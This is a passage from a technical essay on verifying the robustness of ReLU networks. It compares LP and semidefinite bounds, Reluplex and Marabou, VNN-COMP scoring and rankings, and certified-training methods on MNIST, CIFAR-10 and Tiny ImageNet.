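In the LP half of the proof, each weighted sum ranges from −d to d, so at the centre of the ball the triangle around the ReLU allows an output of d/2, although the true output is 0. All m units can have this output at once.

For the SDP, recall that every hidden unit satisfies z·z = z·w, where w is the vector for its weighted sum. Let Z be the square root of the sum of ‖z‖² over all hidden units, and define W in the same way for the weighted sums. Adding up the equations gives Z² ≤ ZW by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so Z is at most W. The d pixel vectors have length at most 1, so W is at most √d times the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which measures how far the matrix can stretch a vector. The sum of m projections is at most √m times Z. Putting these together, the SDP's maximum is at most √m ·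 √d · (spectral norm), and the norm of a random matrix of 1s and −1s is only of the order √m + √d. (The printed proof has two misprints, in a norm and in a matrix entry, but neither affects the result.)

With 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, as in the MNIST networks, the LP's maximum is at least 196,000. The spectral norm is about 50, so the SDP's maximum is at most about 31,500. The true maximum is at least about 14,000, because setting each input to 1 or −1 to match the sign of the sum of its weights gives an output at least that large. For these networks, the SDP therefore overestimates the true maximum by at most a factor of a little over two, and the LP by at least a factor of six.

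The theorem describes conditions that are particularly bad for the LP. Because the ball is centred at zero and the units have no bias terms, every ReLU can switch between active and inactive. In a trained network, many ReLUs may keep the same state throughout a small ball, and the LP treats those exactly. The theorem makes it plausible that the SDP will give a tighter bound on a network where many ReLUs switch, but only tests on trained networks can show how much tighter.

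A gap of this size also appears for a ball that limits the sum of the squared changes to the inputs. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows that for a layer of n ReLUs, with the ball centred at zero, a semidefinite relaxation can improve on bound propagation by a factor of up to √n.

### Adding layers

With several hidden layers, each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and the same conditions apply at each layer. The program also needs lower and upper bounds on each hidden unit, like l and u for the pixels. Raghunathan and colleagues compute these bounds by interval arithmetic, which Reluplex also uses to tighten its bounds.

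The calculation gives limits on a unit's weighted sum. Applying the ReLU to these limits gives the range of the unit's output, but the paper's formula omits this step. Taken literally, the formula would give a permanently inactive unit a negative upper limit, which would exclude its true output of zero.

Interval arithmetic treats every unit separately, so the ranges widen from layer to layer. In the two-unit example, z₁ and z₂ each range from 0 to 2ε. A unit in the next layer that adds them would get a range of 0 to 4ε, although their sum never exceeds 2ε.

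The ranges are still essential because they limit how long a hidden unit's vector can be for a given projection, and so how far it can tilt away from e. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out the ranges for the hidden layers, more than 90% of images lacked a certificate.

A deliberately pointless network shows both effects. Since max(0, x) is never negative, applying a second ReLU to it changes nothing. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, uses this network to explain why the SDP becomes looser with depth. Suppose x may lie between −1 and 1, and consider the outputs that the relaxation allows when the projection of x is 0:

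| Network and conditions | Largest output allowed | True output |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two ReLUs, no range for the first one's output | 0.65 | 0 |
| Two ReLUs, first one's output between 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The range removes only part of the extra looseness. The LP stays at 0.50 in this example because it is exact for a ReLU with a non-negative input.

Zhang also tested how often the relaxation is exact on a modified attack problem, where the attacker tries to bring a layer's output close to a chosen target. On a convolutional network, it was exact in every trial with one layer and in no trial with two or more. For the ordinary attack problem, the SDP is often loose even with one hidden layer, as the two-pixel network shows.

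### Results on three foreign networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the second SDP bound on three MNIST networks, none of which had been trained on it. The first was the network from their first paper, trained on the first SDP bound, and the second was the network that Wong and Kolter had trained on the LP bound. Both have a single hidden layer of 500 units. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, and Raghunathan's group trained it against PGD attacks with ε = 0.3, without using a certificate.

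They applied each method to the same 1,000 random test images, with ε = 0.1:

| | Trained on the first SDP bound | Trained on the LP bound | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack error (PGD) | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Certified error, second SDP bound | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Certified error, LP bound | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Certified error, first SDP bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The most important case is the PGD-trained network, which was not trained to be verifiable. The second SDP bound certified 82% of the images on this network. The LP certified none, and the first SDP bound does not apply to a network of that depth.

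The new bound also did better than the bounds used in training. On the first network it reduced the certified error from 35% to 20%, so most of the original gap between attack error and certified error came from a loose bound, not from attacks that PGD had missed. On the LP-trained network it improved on the LP by two percentage points. The gain is small, but training had pushed the weights towards the special conditions in which the LP is tight and had not done the same for the SDP.

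For the LP-trained network, the attack error and the LP certified error are both four points lower here than in *Certified defenses against adversarial examples*. For the SDP-trained network, the LP certified error is two points lower. A random sample of 1,000 images would seldom shift an error rate by four points, so the two papers may have used different versions of the LP-trained network. Which version was used hardly affects the comparison, since the LP and the new SDP are close on that network either way.

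The new certificates take much longer to compute. The first SDP covered every image at once, but the second includes the limits of the ball around one image, so it has to be solved again for each image. On a four-core processor, each SDP took about 25 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for an LP. Even if those 25 minutes cover all nine wrong digits for an image, 1,000 images would take more than 17 days.

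In the published NeurIPS reviews of Raghunathan and colleagues' paper, one reviewer praised the method as the first to verify independently trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, while another doubted that it would ever scale beyond toy problems. The first reviewer also asked why the LP-trained network was so small, given that Wong and Kolter had certified a much lower error on larger ones. The comparison shows that the new bound is tight on networks of this size. But training a convolutional network on the looser LP bound had already achieved a certified error of 5.8%, so the comparison doesn't show that certifying an independently trained network is the best way to get a low certified error.

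### How much of the remaining gap was real

Raghunathan and colleagues suspected that stronger attacks would close part of the nine-point gap on the PGD-trained network. Under PGD attack, the correct digit's score exceeded the highest wrong digit's score by an average of only 1.2 for uncertified images, compared with 4.5 for certified ones.

Later evidence suggests that the bound was more to blame. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, returned to the same three networks with an equivalent SDP, a faster solver and tighter ranges for the hidden units. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang were among the authors. On 500 test images, again with ε = 0.1, their results correspond to these error rates:

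| | Trained on the first SDP bound | Trained on the LP bound | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack error (PGD) | 13.6% | 18.8% | 6.6% |
| Certified error, second SDP bound | 14.8% | 19.8% | 9.0% |
| Certified error, LP bound | 60.5% | 20.6% | 73.4% |

On the PGD-trained network, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to 2.4, or 12 of the 500 images, so most of the images that had lacked a certificate were probably robust.

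Dathathri and colleagues attribute the improvement to replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN, a bound-propagation method that gives narrower ranges. This is a reasonable explanation for the PGD-trained network, which has three hidden layers. It can't fully explain the improvement on the other two networks, which have a single hidden layer, because interval arithmetic already gives exact ranges there. On the first network the LP's certified error also fell, from 97% to 60.5%, although the LP should not have changed. Something else in the set-up probably differed, perhaps whether the attacker could give pixels impossible brightness values. The 2018 and 2020 figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but in both sets the SDP does far better than the LP on the two networks that were not trained on the LP bound.

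### Closer to Reluplex's task, but still incomplete

Much like Reluplex, the second SDP takes a trained ReLU network and a set of inputs. An engineer could therefore apply it after training, which was rarely worthwhile with the first bound. The inputs can be any set described by linear and quadratic constraints, such as an l-infinity ball or a set that limits the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

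The engineer would still not always get an answer. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a bound that isn't negative may only mean that the relaxation is loose. Where Reluplex would return a violating input, the SDP returns a table of products, which does not correspond to any actual run of the network unless it has rank one.

One can still read the pixels' projections from the table and test the resulting image. For the two-pixel network at ε = 0.15, the bound on the margin is +0.11, and the projections give a left pixel of 0.65 and a right pixel of 0.50. The network labels that image "marked", so it is an adversarial example. At ε = 0.11, the bound is still positive, at +0.02, and the projections give 0.61 and 0.50. The network correctly labels this image "blank". No image within that radius fools the network, but neither the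 bound nor the failed candidate proves this.

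## Venues, benchmarks and measures of success

By the end of 2018, both groups could analyse a network that was already trained, but their published results are hard to compare because they measured success differently. Katz and colleagues counted solved queries, while Raghunathan and colleagues reported error rates over a test set.

| | Reluplex | The two semidefinite papers |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | CAV | ICLR and NeurIPS |
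| What reviewers probably expect | Proofs about the procedure, and a program that beats existing solvers | Better numbers than rival methods on a standard dataset |
| Inputs | 5 | 784 |
| Network | Six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs | One hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, or three of 200, 100 and 50 |
| Property | Ten requirements on the advisories, plus robustness at a few points | The label stays correct throughout an l-infinity ball |
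| Unit of result | A solved query and its running time | An error rate over a test set |
| Treatment of failure | Listed separately as a time-out | Counted as an error |
| Baseline | Four SMT solvers and Gurobi | Norm bounds, the LP bound and the PGD attack |
| Released | Solver, networks and properties | Code, data and experiments |

The row on reviewers is partly guesswork. The Reluplex entry is based on the paper's contents, because CAV does not publish its reviews. The semidefinite entry has some support from the published NeurIPS reviews of the second semidefinite paper.

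CAV is a conference for people who prove hardware and software correct. They want a solver that is correct as well as fast, and that they can run on their own problems. Katz and colleagues therefore proved that Reluplex is sound and complete, then timed it against other solvers on the same queries.

Each of the aircraft networks' five inputs is a physical quantity, so engineers could write the requirements themselves. No range of pixel values defines a handwritten seven, so Raghunathan and colleagues had to start from images that people had already labelled and require the network to give nearby images the same label. The networks were similar in size, with 300 ReLUs in each aircraft network and 350 or 500 in the image networks.

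Machine-learning researchers mostly compare methods on shared datasets, and an error rate makes that easy. They can also use it to estimate how a method would do on images outside the test set. If 18% of 1,000 random test images lack a certificate, the rate among new digits from the same source should be within about 2.4 percentage points of that.

An error rate for Reluplex's queries would mean little, because the queries are not a sample from a larger population and the rate depends mostly on which properties somebody chose to write down. Of the 171 main queries, 41 did not end in UNSAT, which could be called a "certified error" of 24%. But 35 of those 41 came from property 2, which the engineers later decided was wrong. Without property 2, the figure is about 4%.

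The baselines differ for a similar reason. A new solver only needs to be compared with other solvers. An upper bound on error needs to be compared with other bounds and also with an attack, which helps show how loose the bound is. A certified error of 18% is nearly exact if the true worst-case error is 17%, but if the true error is 2%, the bound's looseness accounts for 16 of the 18 percentage points.

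### One set of results scored both ways

The same result can look very different depending on the unit used to report it. For the PGD-trained network in the second semidefinite paper, the semidefinite bound certified about 820 of 1,000 test images, PGD found adversarial examples for about 90, and about 90 remained undecided. Raghunathan and colleagues reported this as a certified error of 18%, whereas in Reluplex's terms it would be about 910 solved queries (820 UNSAT and 90 SAT) and 90 unknown.

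This conversion is only illustrative. Nobody posed these images as queries, and the SAT answers would come from the attack, not from the semidefinite program. It also counts each image as one query, although Raghunathan and colleagues bound each of the nine wrong classes separately. Counting each class as a query would give 9,000 queries and probably a higher share solved.

The first row below is the actual result, and the other two are invented for comparison:

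| | Certified | Broken by an attack | Undecided | Certified error | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained network | 820 | 90 | 90 | 18% | 910 |
| All undecided images turn out to be breakable | 820 | 180 | 0 | 18% | 1,000 |
| A much more fragile network | 90 | 820 | 90 | 91% | 910 |

In the second row, a better solver has settled every open case, but the certified error is unchanged. The number of solved queries is unchanged in the third row, even though an attacker can fool the network on 82% of the images. Certified error depends on the quality of both the network and the method. The number of solved queries mainly reflects the solver's performance, so it is almost no help in deciding whether to use the network.

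Both groups published enough detail to avoid the worst of this problem. Raghunathan and colleagues reported the attack error alongside the certified error, and Katz and colleagues listed SAT and UNSAT answers separately. The problem arises when someone reduces the results to one number, as a competition has to do.

### The rules of VNN-COMP

Since 2020, researchers from both traditions have been able to compare their methods in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). According to its website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop. In recent years it has taken place each July alongside the CAV conference.

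*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. An *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances whose time limits should add up to no more than six hours. The organisers run every tool themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer, whether SAT or UNSAT, earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool scores zero on an instance if it answers "unknown", crashes or runs out of time.

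The organisers raised the penalty for a wrong answer to 150 in 2023 and stopped giving a bonus for speed, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. Under these rules, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up each tool's scores across benchmarks. Every benchmark therefore carries the same weight, although one 2026 benchmark has 12 instances and another has 1,080. If the best tool solves everything, a single instance is worth 8.3 points in the small benchmark and 0.09 in the large one. A tool can also score 100 without solving every instance. On the hardest image benchmark of 2026, the winner got 100 for solving 38 of 60.

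For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the rules must cover disagreements between tools. A tool that answers SAT must supply a violating input, and the organisers run the network on it to check that it breaks the property. This is sensible because an UNSAT answer has no equally simple check, but it means a wrong UNSAT answer earns 10 points if no other tool finds a violation.

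SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, runs the network on many sample inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and answers UNSAT if those look safe. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) credit it with 1,122 correct UNSAT answers and list 55 wrong results. They also rescored the competition with a tolerance of one millionth when checking violating inputs, to allow for rounding differences between machines. More violations then counted as valid, and 382 of SobolBox's credited answers were reclassified as wrong.

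Under the organisers' compromise for 2026, a violating input must lie exactly within the permitted region. If the network's output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the organisers don't use that input to penalise tools that answered UNSAT.

### Entrants and placings

Reluplex's successor is Marabou, a solver that Katz, Barrett and a larger team presented at CAV in 2019. The other three Reluplex authors also took part. Marabou did well in the competition for a while and then stopped appearing in the rankings:

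| Year | Tools ranked | Highest possible score | First | Second | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 1,000 | α,β-CROWN (930.9) | Marabou (594.1) | 2nd |
| 2024 | 8 | 1,200 | α,β-CROWN (1,200.0) | PyRAT (1,000.8) | 3rd (751.0) |
| 2024, corrected | 8 | 1,200 | α,β-CROWN (1,200.0) | NeuralSAT (1,113.1) | 4th (751.0) |
| 2025 | 7 | 1,600 | α,β-CROWN (1,566.9) | NeuralSAT (1,430.2) | not ranked |
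| 2026 | 13 | 2,400 | α,β-CROWN (2,344.0) | Vibecheck (2,278.6) | not ranked |

(From 2024 on, these are scores for the main track, which consists of the benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for.)

The 2024 competition has two rows because of a formatting problem. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, explain that the tools NeuralSAT and CORA reported results in a slightly different format from the one the scoring program required. The program marked correct answers as wrong, and NeuralSAT came last with a score of zero. After the organisers fixed this, NeuralSAT came second.

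Marabou also had trouble that year with a sentence-classification benchmark. It answered 675 of the 1,080 queries correctly, but the organisers penalised it on 402 others, which brought its total to −53,550 points. Because a benchmark score can't fall below zero, Marabou lost only the 62.5 points that its correct answers would have earned, and those points wouldn't have changed its place.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, Marabou found adversarial examples for 30 of the 200 images and did not prove robustness for any. The organisers gave it a score of 20.1, but its certified error on the same run would have been 100%.

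Marabou was not among the seven tools ranked in 2025 or the 13 tools of July 2026, although Haoze Wu, one of its main developers, helped write the reports for both years. Reluplex's basic design is still present in another form in NeuralSAT, which also has the architecture of an SMT solver.

The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was new. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It finished within 3% of the winner.

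α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, has won every year since 2023. One might suspect that the choice of benchmarks helps it, because its own team proposed seven of the 24 in the main track of 2026. But for at least three of those, the team had removed the instances that a basic version of its method could already solve. And with 2,344 points out of 2,400, the tool must also have done very well on the benchmarks that other people proposed.

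No competing tool seems to use semidefinite relaxations. None of the tool descriptions for 2023, 2025 or 2026 mentions one. The 2024 entrants all competed in other years too, except NeVer2, which uses bound propagation and a different kind of set representation. A developer could have left a semidefinite step out of the description, but that would be a strange omission.

The time limits alone may explain this. In 2018 each semidefinite program took Raghunathan and colleagues about 25 minutes, so they could have solved 14 in six hours. The CIFAR-100 benchmark allows 100 seconds per image. Faster semidefinite solvers have appeared since, but nobody seems to have entered one.

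### Queries about fixed networks

The competition follows Reluplex in form. Tools return SAT or UNSAT for each query, and properties are written in a format that began as a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard SMT solver language, which Barrett helps maintain. The format's 2026 version can also express properties that involve several runs of the same network, such as global robustness.

Some of the benchmarks also draw on Reluplex. The ten aircraft properties are still a benchmark, now with 186 queries because the organisers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. In 2026 three tools solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, so this benchmark no longer separates the best tools. Another benchmark turns random 3-SAT instances into ReLU networks, using a construction based on Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. Its author knows the right answers in advance and can use them to identify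 solvers that give wrong answers.

Many of the image benchmarks came from the machine-learning tradition. The rules don't penalise incomplete methods for answering "unknown", so a tool can earn points by trying a quick attack and a quick bound, then giving up on the queries that neither settles. One entrant, a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, does exactly this. It solved 92 of the 186 aircraft queries and 147 of the 180 queries in a benchmark of image classifiers.

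The competition does not cover training. Every network comes with fixed weights that a tool may not change, so a training method, such as Raghunathan and colleagues' first one, cannot be entered as a tool. People who train networks for verification can only submit them as a benchmark for other people's tools, as CORA's developers did in 2024 with networks trained in three different ways.

A benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen proposed for 2026 shows what gets lost. He took six image classifiers that had undergone certified training and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, and differ only in width. Ladner and colleagues give their accuracies and time-outs at ε = 2/255. Converted to error rates, and assuming that every image without a certificate or a time-out is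 one the network gets wrong or an attacker can break, the figures are:

| | Clean error | Time-outs | Certified error | Range for the true worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 16.5% | 6.6% | 34.0% | 27.4% to 34.0% |
| Wider | 14.6% | 14.3% | 39.7% | 25.4% to 39.7% |

The standard network's certified error is almost six points lower, but the solver timed out more than twice as often on the wider network. If the same share of timed-out images is in fact robust on both networks, the wider network is better once that share exceeds about 74%. Comparing the two requires a separate count of time-outs, and ideally fewer time-outs, because neither certified error nor the number of solved queries is enough to determine which network is better.

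The competition used only 60 of these 60,000 cases, ten for each network, and Kaulen picked them so that slow and unsolved ones made up more than half. This selection is good for separating strong tools from weak ones, but it means that the share of solved cases no longer shows how robust the networks are. A faster solver or different training could eliminate the 1,433 time-outs on the wider network, but only the faster solver can earn points in the competition.

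## Checking an existing network or training one that can be checked

When nobody can verify a network, researchers can build a faster solver or train the network differently, and the two Stanford groups started with different remedies. Katz and colleagues took the weights as given, so if the solver timed out, somebody had to build a better one. *Certified defenses against adversarial examples* proposes changing the network instead, using training to find weights for which the bound is tight. Neither group kept strictly to its approach. Three of the Reluplex authors soon suggested that users might design networks to suit verification, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang devoted their second paper to networks trained in other ways.

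### Measuring attacks and defences exactly

The two lines of work met in a small experiment on MNIST. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (originally titled *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*), Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to find the smallest change to an image that makes a network give it a chosen wrong label. They began with an adversarial example from an ordinary attack, took its distance from the image as an upper limit, and ran a binary search. They lowered the upper limit whenever Reluplex found a closer example and raised the lower limit whenever it returned UNSAT. They stopped when the limits were within 0.001 of each other, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

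The network had three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs and an accuracy of 97%. Carlini and colleagues ran 90 searches, one for each of the nine wrong labels for ten test images, on a normally trained version of the network and again on one trained against PGD. They repeated everything with the l1 distance, which adds up the changes to all the pixels. Reluplex can handle this distance because |x| equals max(0, 2x) − x, but it needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

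| Training | Distance | Searches finished | Average distance, attack | Average distance, Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Against PGD | l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Normal | l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Against PGD | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

(The averages cover only the searches that finished.)

In the l-infinity searches, the attack on average came within about 12% of the smallest possible change. In many cases, though, a change 30% or 40% smaller would have been enough. The attack had followed the gradient to a local minimum, and taking random steps first did not help much.

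To judge the defence, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 l-infinity searches that finished on both networks. Adversarial training raised the average smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, although it made the distance smaller in seven of the 35 cases. This proves that, for these cases, the defence did more than defeat the attacks known at the time. But these cases may not be typical, because they are the ones Reluplex could finish. Over all 90 cases, using the best distance found before any time-out, the average rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3, but many of those distances are not proven minima.

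Carlini and colleagues saw an advantage in adversarial training over certified defences, which at the time worked only on small networks. Adversarial training can be applied to networks of any size, so a proof that it works on a small network gives some reason to trust the method on a large one. They acknowledged that this is no guarantee.

*Certified defenses against adversarial examples* compares the SDP-trained network with this 72-unit network, which does much worse. However, the 72-unit network got four of the ten images wrong without any attack. A network with 97% accuracy would get that many wrong less than once in 5,000 samples of ten, so the figures probably come from the adversarially trained version, whose accuracy must have been much lower.

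Carlini and colleagues were puzzled that Reluplex finished 81 searches on the adversarially trained network and only 38 on the other, although neither was trained to be verifiable. They suspected that fewer ReLUs were changing state in the adversarially trained network, but found no significant difference between the networks in how many changed from the original image to the adversarial one. That count compares only two points in the ball, so it can miss ReLUs that switch elsewhere.

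Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) offer another explanation in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. For a linear classifier, an attacker's gain is ε times the l1 norm of the weights, so adversarial training penalises that norm, which tends to push many weights to zero. They saw a similar trend in deeper networks, and exact solvers run faster when more weights are zero.

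### How training tightens a bound

The LP relaxation can be loose only at ReLUs that switch. Raghunathan and colleagues found that about 20% of ReLUs switched in the LP-trained network, compared with 75% in the SDP-trained one.

In the two-pixel network, training can bring this about by adding 0.2 to the weighted sum in each hidden unit and 0.4 to the score of "blank". The margin for the mid-grey image is still −0.25, but at ε = 0.10 each weighted sum now ranges from 0 to 0.4 instead of from −0.2 to 0.2. Both ReLUs stay active, so the network is linear within the ball.

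| Network at ε = 0.10 | True worst-case margin | LP bound | First SDP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| With the added constants | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The LP bound now equals the true worst case, although the network is no more robust than before. The first SDP bound stays the same because it depends only on the weights and the margin at the centre, which haven't changed.

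Training on the SDP bound does not push weighted sums away from zero, so hundreds of ReLUs can still switch between active and inactive, and each one can loosen the LP bound.

The added constants also have a drawback. The original network labels an image with a left pixel of 0.5 and a right pixel of 0.9 as "marked", by a margin of 0.15, but the altered network labels it "blank". A larger network might have other units that could detect such images, but a ReLU that training holds in one state can't bend the decision boundary there.

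### Training for an exact solver

Xiao and colleagues at MIT objected that a certificate of this kind is tied to the training that produced it. They wanted networks that any exact solver could verify more quickly. Since such solvers spend most of their time splitting on ReLUs, they expected a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which can switch, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 that can all switch.

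Their method uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each weighted sum, and adds the penalty

−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the training loss. The product l·u is negative only if the ReLU can switch. The penalty is close to 1 when the range extends far on both sides of zero, and drops to −0.76 or less once the ReLU is stable.

They tested this with the exact solver of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake on a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1, adding one measure at a time:

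| Training | Clean error | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.8% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on the l1 norm of the weights | 1.0% | 82% | 22 s |
| + setting weights below 0.001 to zero | 1.0% | 89% | 12 s |
| + removing ReLUs that rarely change state | 1.1% | 92% | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 1.3% | 94% | 0.5 s |

(The first row is based on 100 images with a limit of an hour each. The others allowed two minutes.)

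Most of the gain came from ordinary methods for removing small weights. The stability penalty then made solving 13 times faster at this radius, and at least four times faster at the larger radii of 0.2 and 0.3. A heavier penalty gave a 65-fold speedup but lowered accuracy by a percentage point.

On CIFAR-10 the penalty made solving only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster, and it hurt accuracy more. At ε = 8/255, the share of images the solver could prove robust rose from 7% to 20%, but the clean error rose from 49% to 60% and the error under PGD attack from 69% to 73%. The network trained with the penalty was probably less robust than the one trained without it, even though the solver could prove robustness for more images.

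### The price in accuracy

The usual approach is now to train with interval arithmetic, which is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Two of the strongest methods of this kind are MTL-IBP and SABR. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss on a PGD example and the loss computed from the intervals. SABR applies the intervals only to a small box around a PGD example.

Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so these methods give up the property that *Certified defenses against adversarial examples* considered essential. A low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust, so a branch-and-bound solver such as α,β-CROWN has to prove it after training.

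Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each of the main methods. Tiny ImageNet, their largest dataset, contains small photographs in 200 classes. Converted to error rates, their results include:

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean error | Attack error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Against PGD | 11.3% | 27.6% | about 100% |
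| | MTL-IBP | 21.2% | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Against PGD | 21.3% | 64.1% | about 100% |
| | MTL-IBP | 45.7% | 64.0% | 64.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Against PGD | 53.2% | 66.8% | about 100% |
| | MTL-IBP | 64.0% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

Certifiable networks have lower clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones, by about 10 percentage points at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, 24 at the larger one and 11 on Tiny ImageNet. Normal training gives a clean error of 8.7% on CIFAR-10 and 52.0% on Tiny ImageNet. The "about 100%" entries are based on the first ten test images, none of which the solver certified within 1,000 seconds. A solver that could certify one image in ten could easily fail on all ten of these.

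On MNIST, training a network so that it can be checked now reduces its accuracy very little. At ε = 0.1, one method in the benchmark has a clean error of 0.8% and a certified error of 1.5%, whereas the SDP-trained network of 2018 had a certified error of 35%.

Better tuning has since lowered error rates on the harder datasets. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* searched for good settings automatically and reduced SABR's clean error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 to 18.0%, with a certified error of 35.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP reached a clean error of 60.3% and a certified error of 69.3%. There was hardly any progress at ε = 8/255, where plain IBP, the oldest method, has a certified error of 64.7%, about as good as its successors. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because researchers in this field commonly tune on the test set. When the same search used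 separate validation images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

Two methods from 2026 try to recover accuracy by learning from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the new network to imitate the teacher's last hidden layer while an IBP-based loss keeps it verifiable. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* trains the new network to imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead, and reports certified accuracy up to 5.4 percentage points higher than imitating the hidden layer gives. Both improve on earlier methods, but De Palma still describes the drop in ordinary accuracy as significant.

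None of the methods in the benchmark derives from the SDP objective. Training methods still put a verifier's bound into the loss, but the bound that prevailed, the interval bound, is the loosest. For the two hidden units of the original two-pixel network at mid-grey, intervals allow a total of 4ε, compared with 3ε for the LP and 2.41ε for the SDP. Mao and colleagues report that training with tighter relaxations often gives worse results, and cite research that attributes this to a loss that is less smooth and sometimes jumps when the weights change slightly. This supports the 2018 argument that a bound should be judged by how far training can lower it, not by how tight it is on other networks. The current methods most closely related to the first SDP bound are probably those that limit a network's Lipschitz constant. According to De Palma, these work best when the sum of the attacker's squared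 changes is limited.

At small radii, a complete verifier can now certify many more images than an incomplete one. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* lists published results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, an incomplete verifier certified 51% of the images and a complete one certified 63%. At ε = 8/255, the complete verifier added less than one percentage point.

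A comparison on a smaller network in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Only 1.5% of the ReLUs could apparently switch under plain IBP, compared with 7.4% under MTL-IBP, yet MTL-IBP had lower clean error (28% against 39%) and lower certified error (43% against 51%). With a good solver, training can leave more ReLUs able to switch and produce a better network. At these radii, the best certified networks depend on both groups' ideas.

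### When nobody can retrain the network

An engineer who bought a network, or who no longer has its training data, may be unable to retrain it. Even when retraining is possible, the available methods may not fit the requirement. Every method that Mao and colleagues tested trains for l-infinity balls around labelled examples. Property 3 of the aircraft networks, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, instead covers a range of physical situations. A developer could try to compute a training bound over that range, but would have to design and tune the method for it.

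One can answer that nobody has to deploy a network they can't verify. A regulator can put the burden of proof on the developer, who then has a reason to choose a verifiable design from the start. This argument is persuasive for collision avoidance, because the certified tables can still be used if a network can't be verified.

It is less persuasive when the only alternative is a verifiable network that makes more mistakes. Suppose that all mistakes are equally bad, that every attack on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network would succeed (the worst case for that network), and that the MTL-IBP network's error under attack equals its certified error. The MTL-IBP network then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 13% of the images at ε = 2/255, or 41% at ε = 8/255. Attacks are probably much rarer than that for a photo-sorting service, but they might not be for a malware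 filter.

Whether a network counts as unverifiable also depends on the verifier. On the PGD-trained MNIST network from the second semidefinite paper, Dathathri and colleagues' semidefinite bound certified most of the images that their LP bound could not. A rule against deploying unverifiable networks would have rejected that network using the LP bound and might have accepted it using the semidefinite bound.

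## How large a network each method can handle

An exact solver's running time depends more on how many of a network's ReLUs can switch between active and inactive than on the network's size. For a semidefinite program, the total number of units matters more, because each unit adds a row to the matrix. Researchers have raised both limits since 2018, and much of the progress came from combining case splits with relaxations.

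### An exact solver that ran out of time

When Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi in 2017, they gave Gurobi an encoding with very large constants. The exact solver of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake also relies on a general-purpose optimiser, but it chooses the constants carefully. Take a ReLU whose weighted sum b lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. With a 0/1 variable d, its output f satisfies

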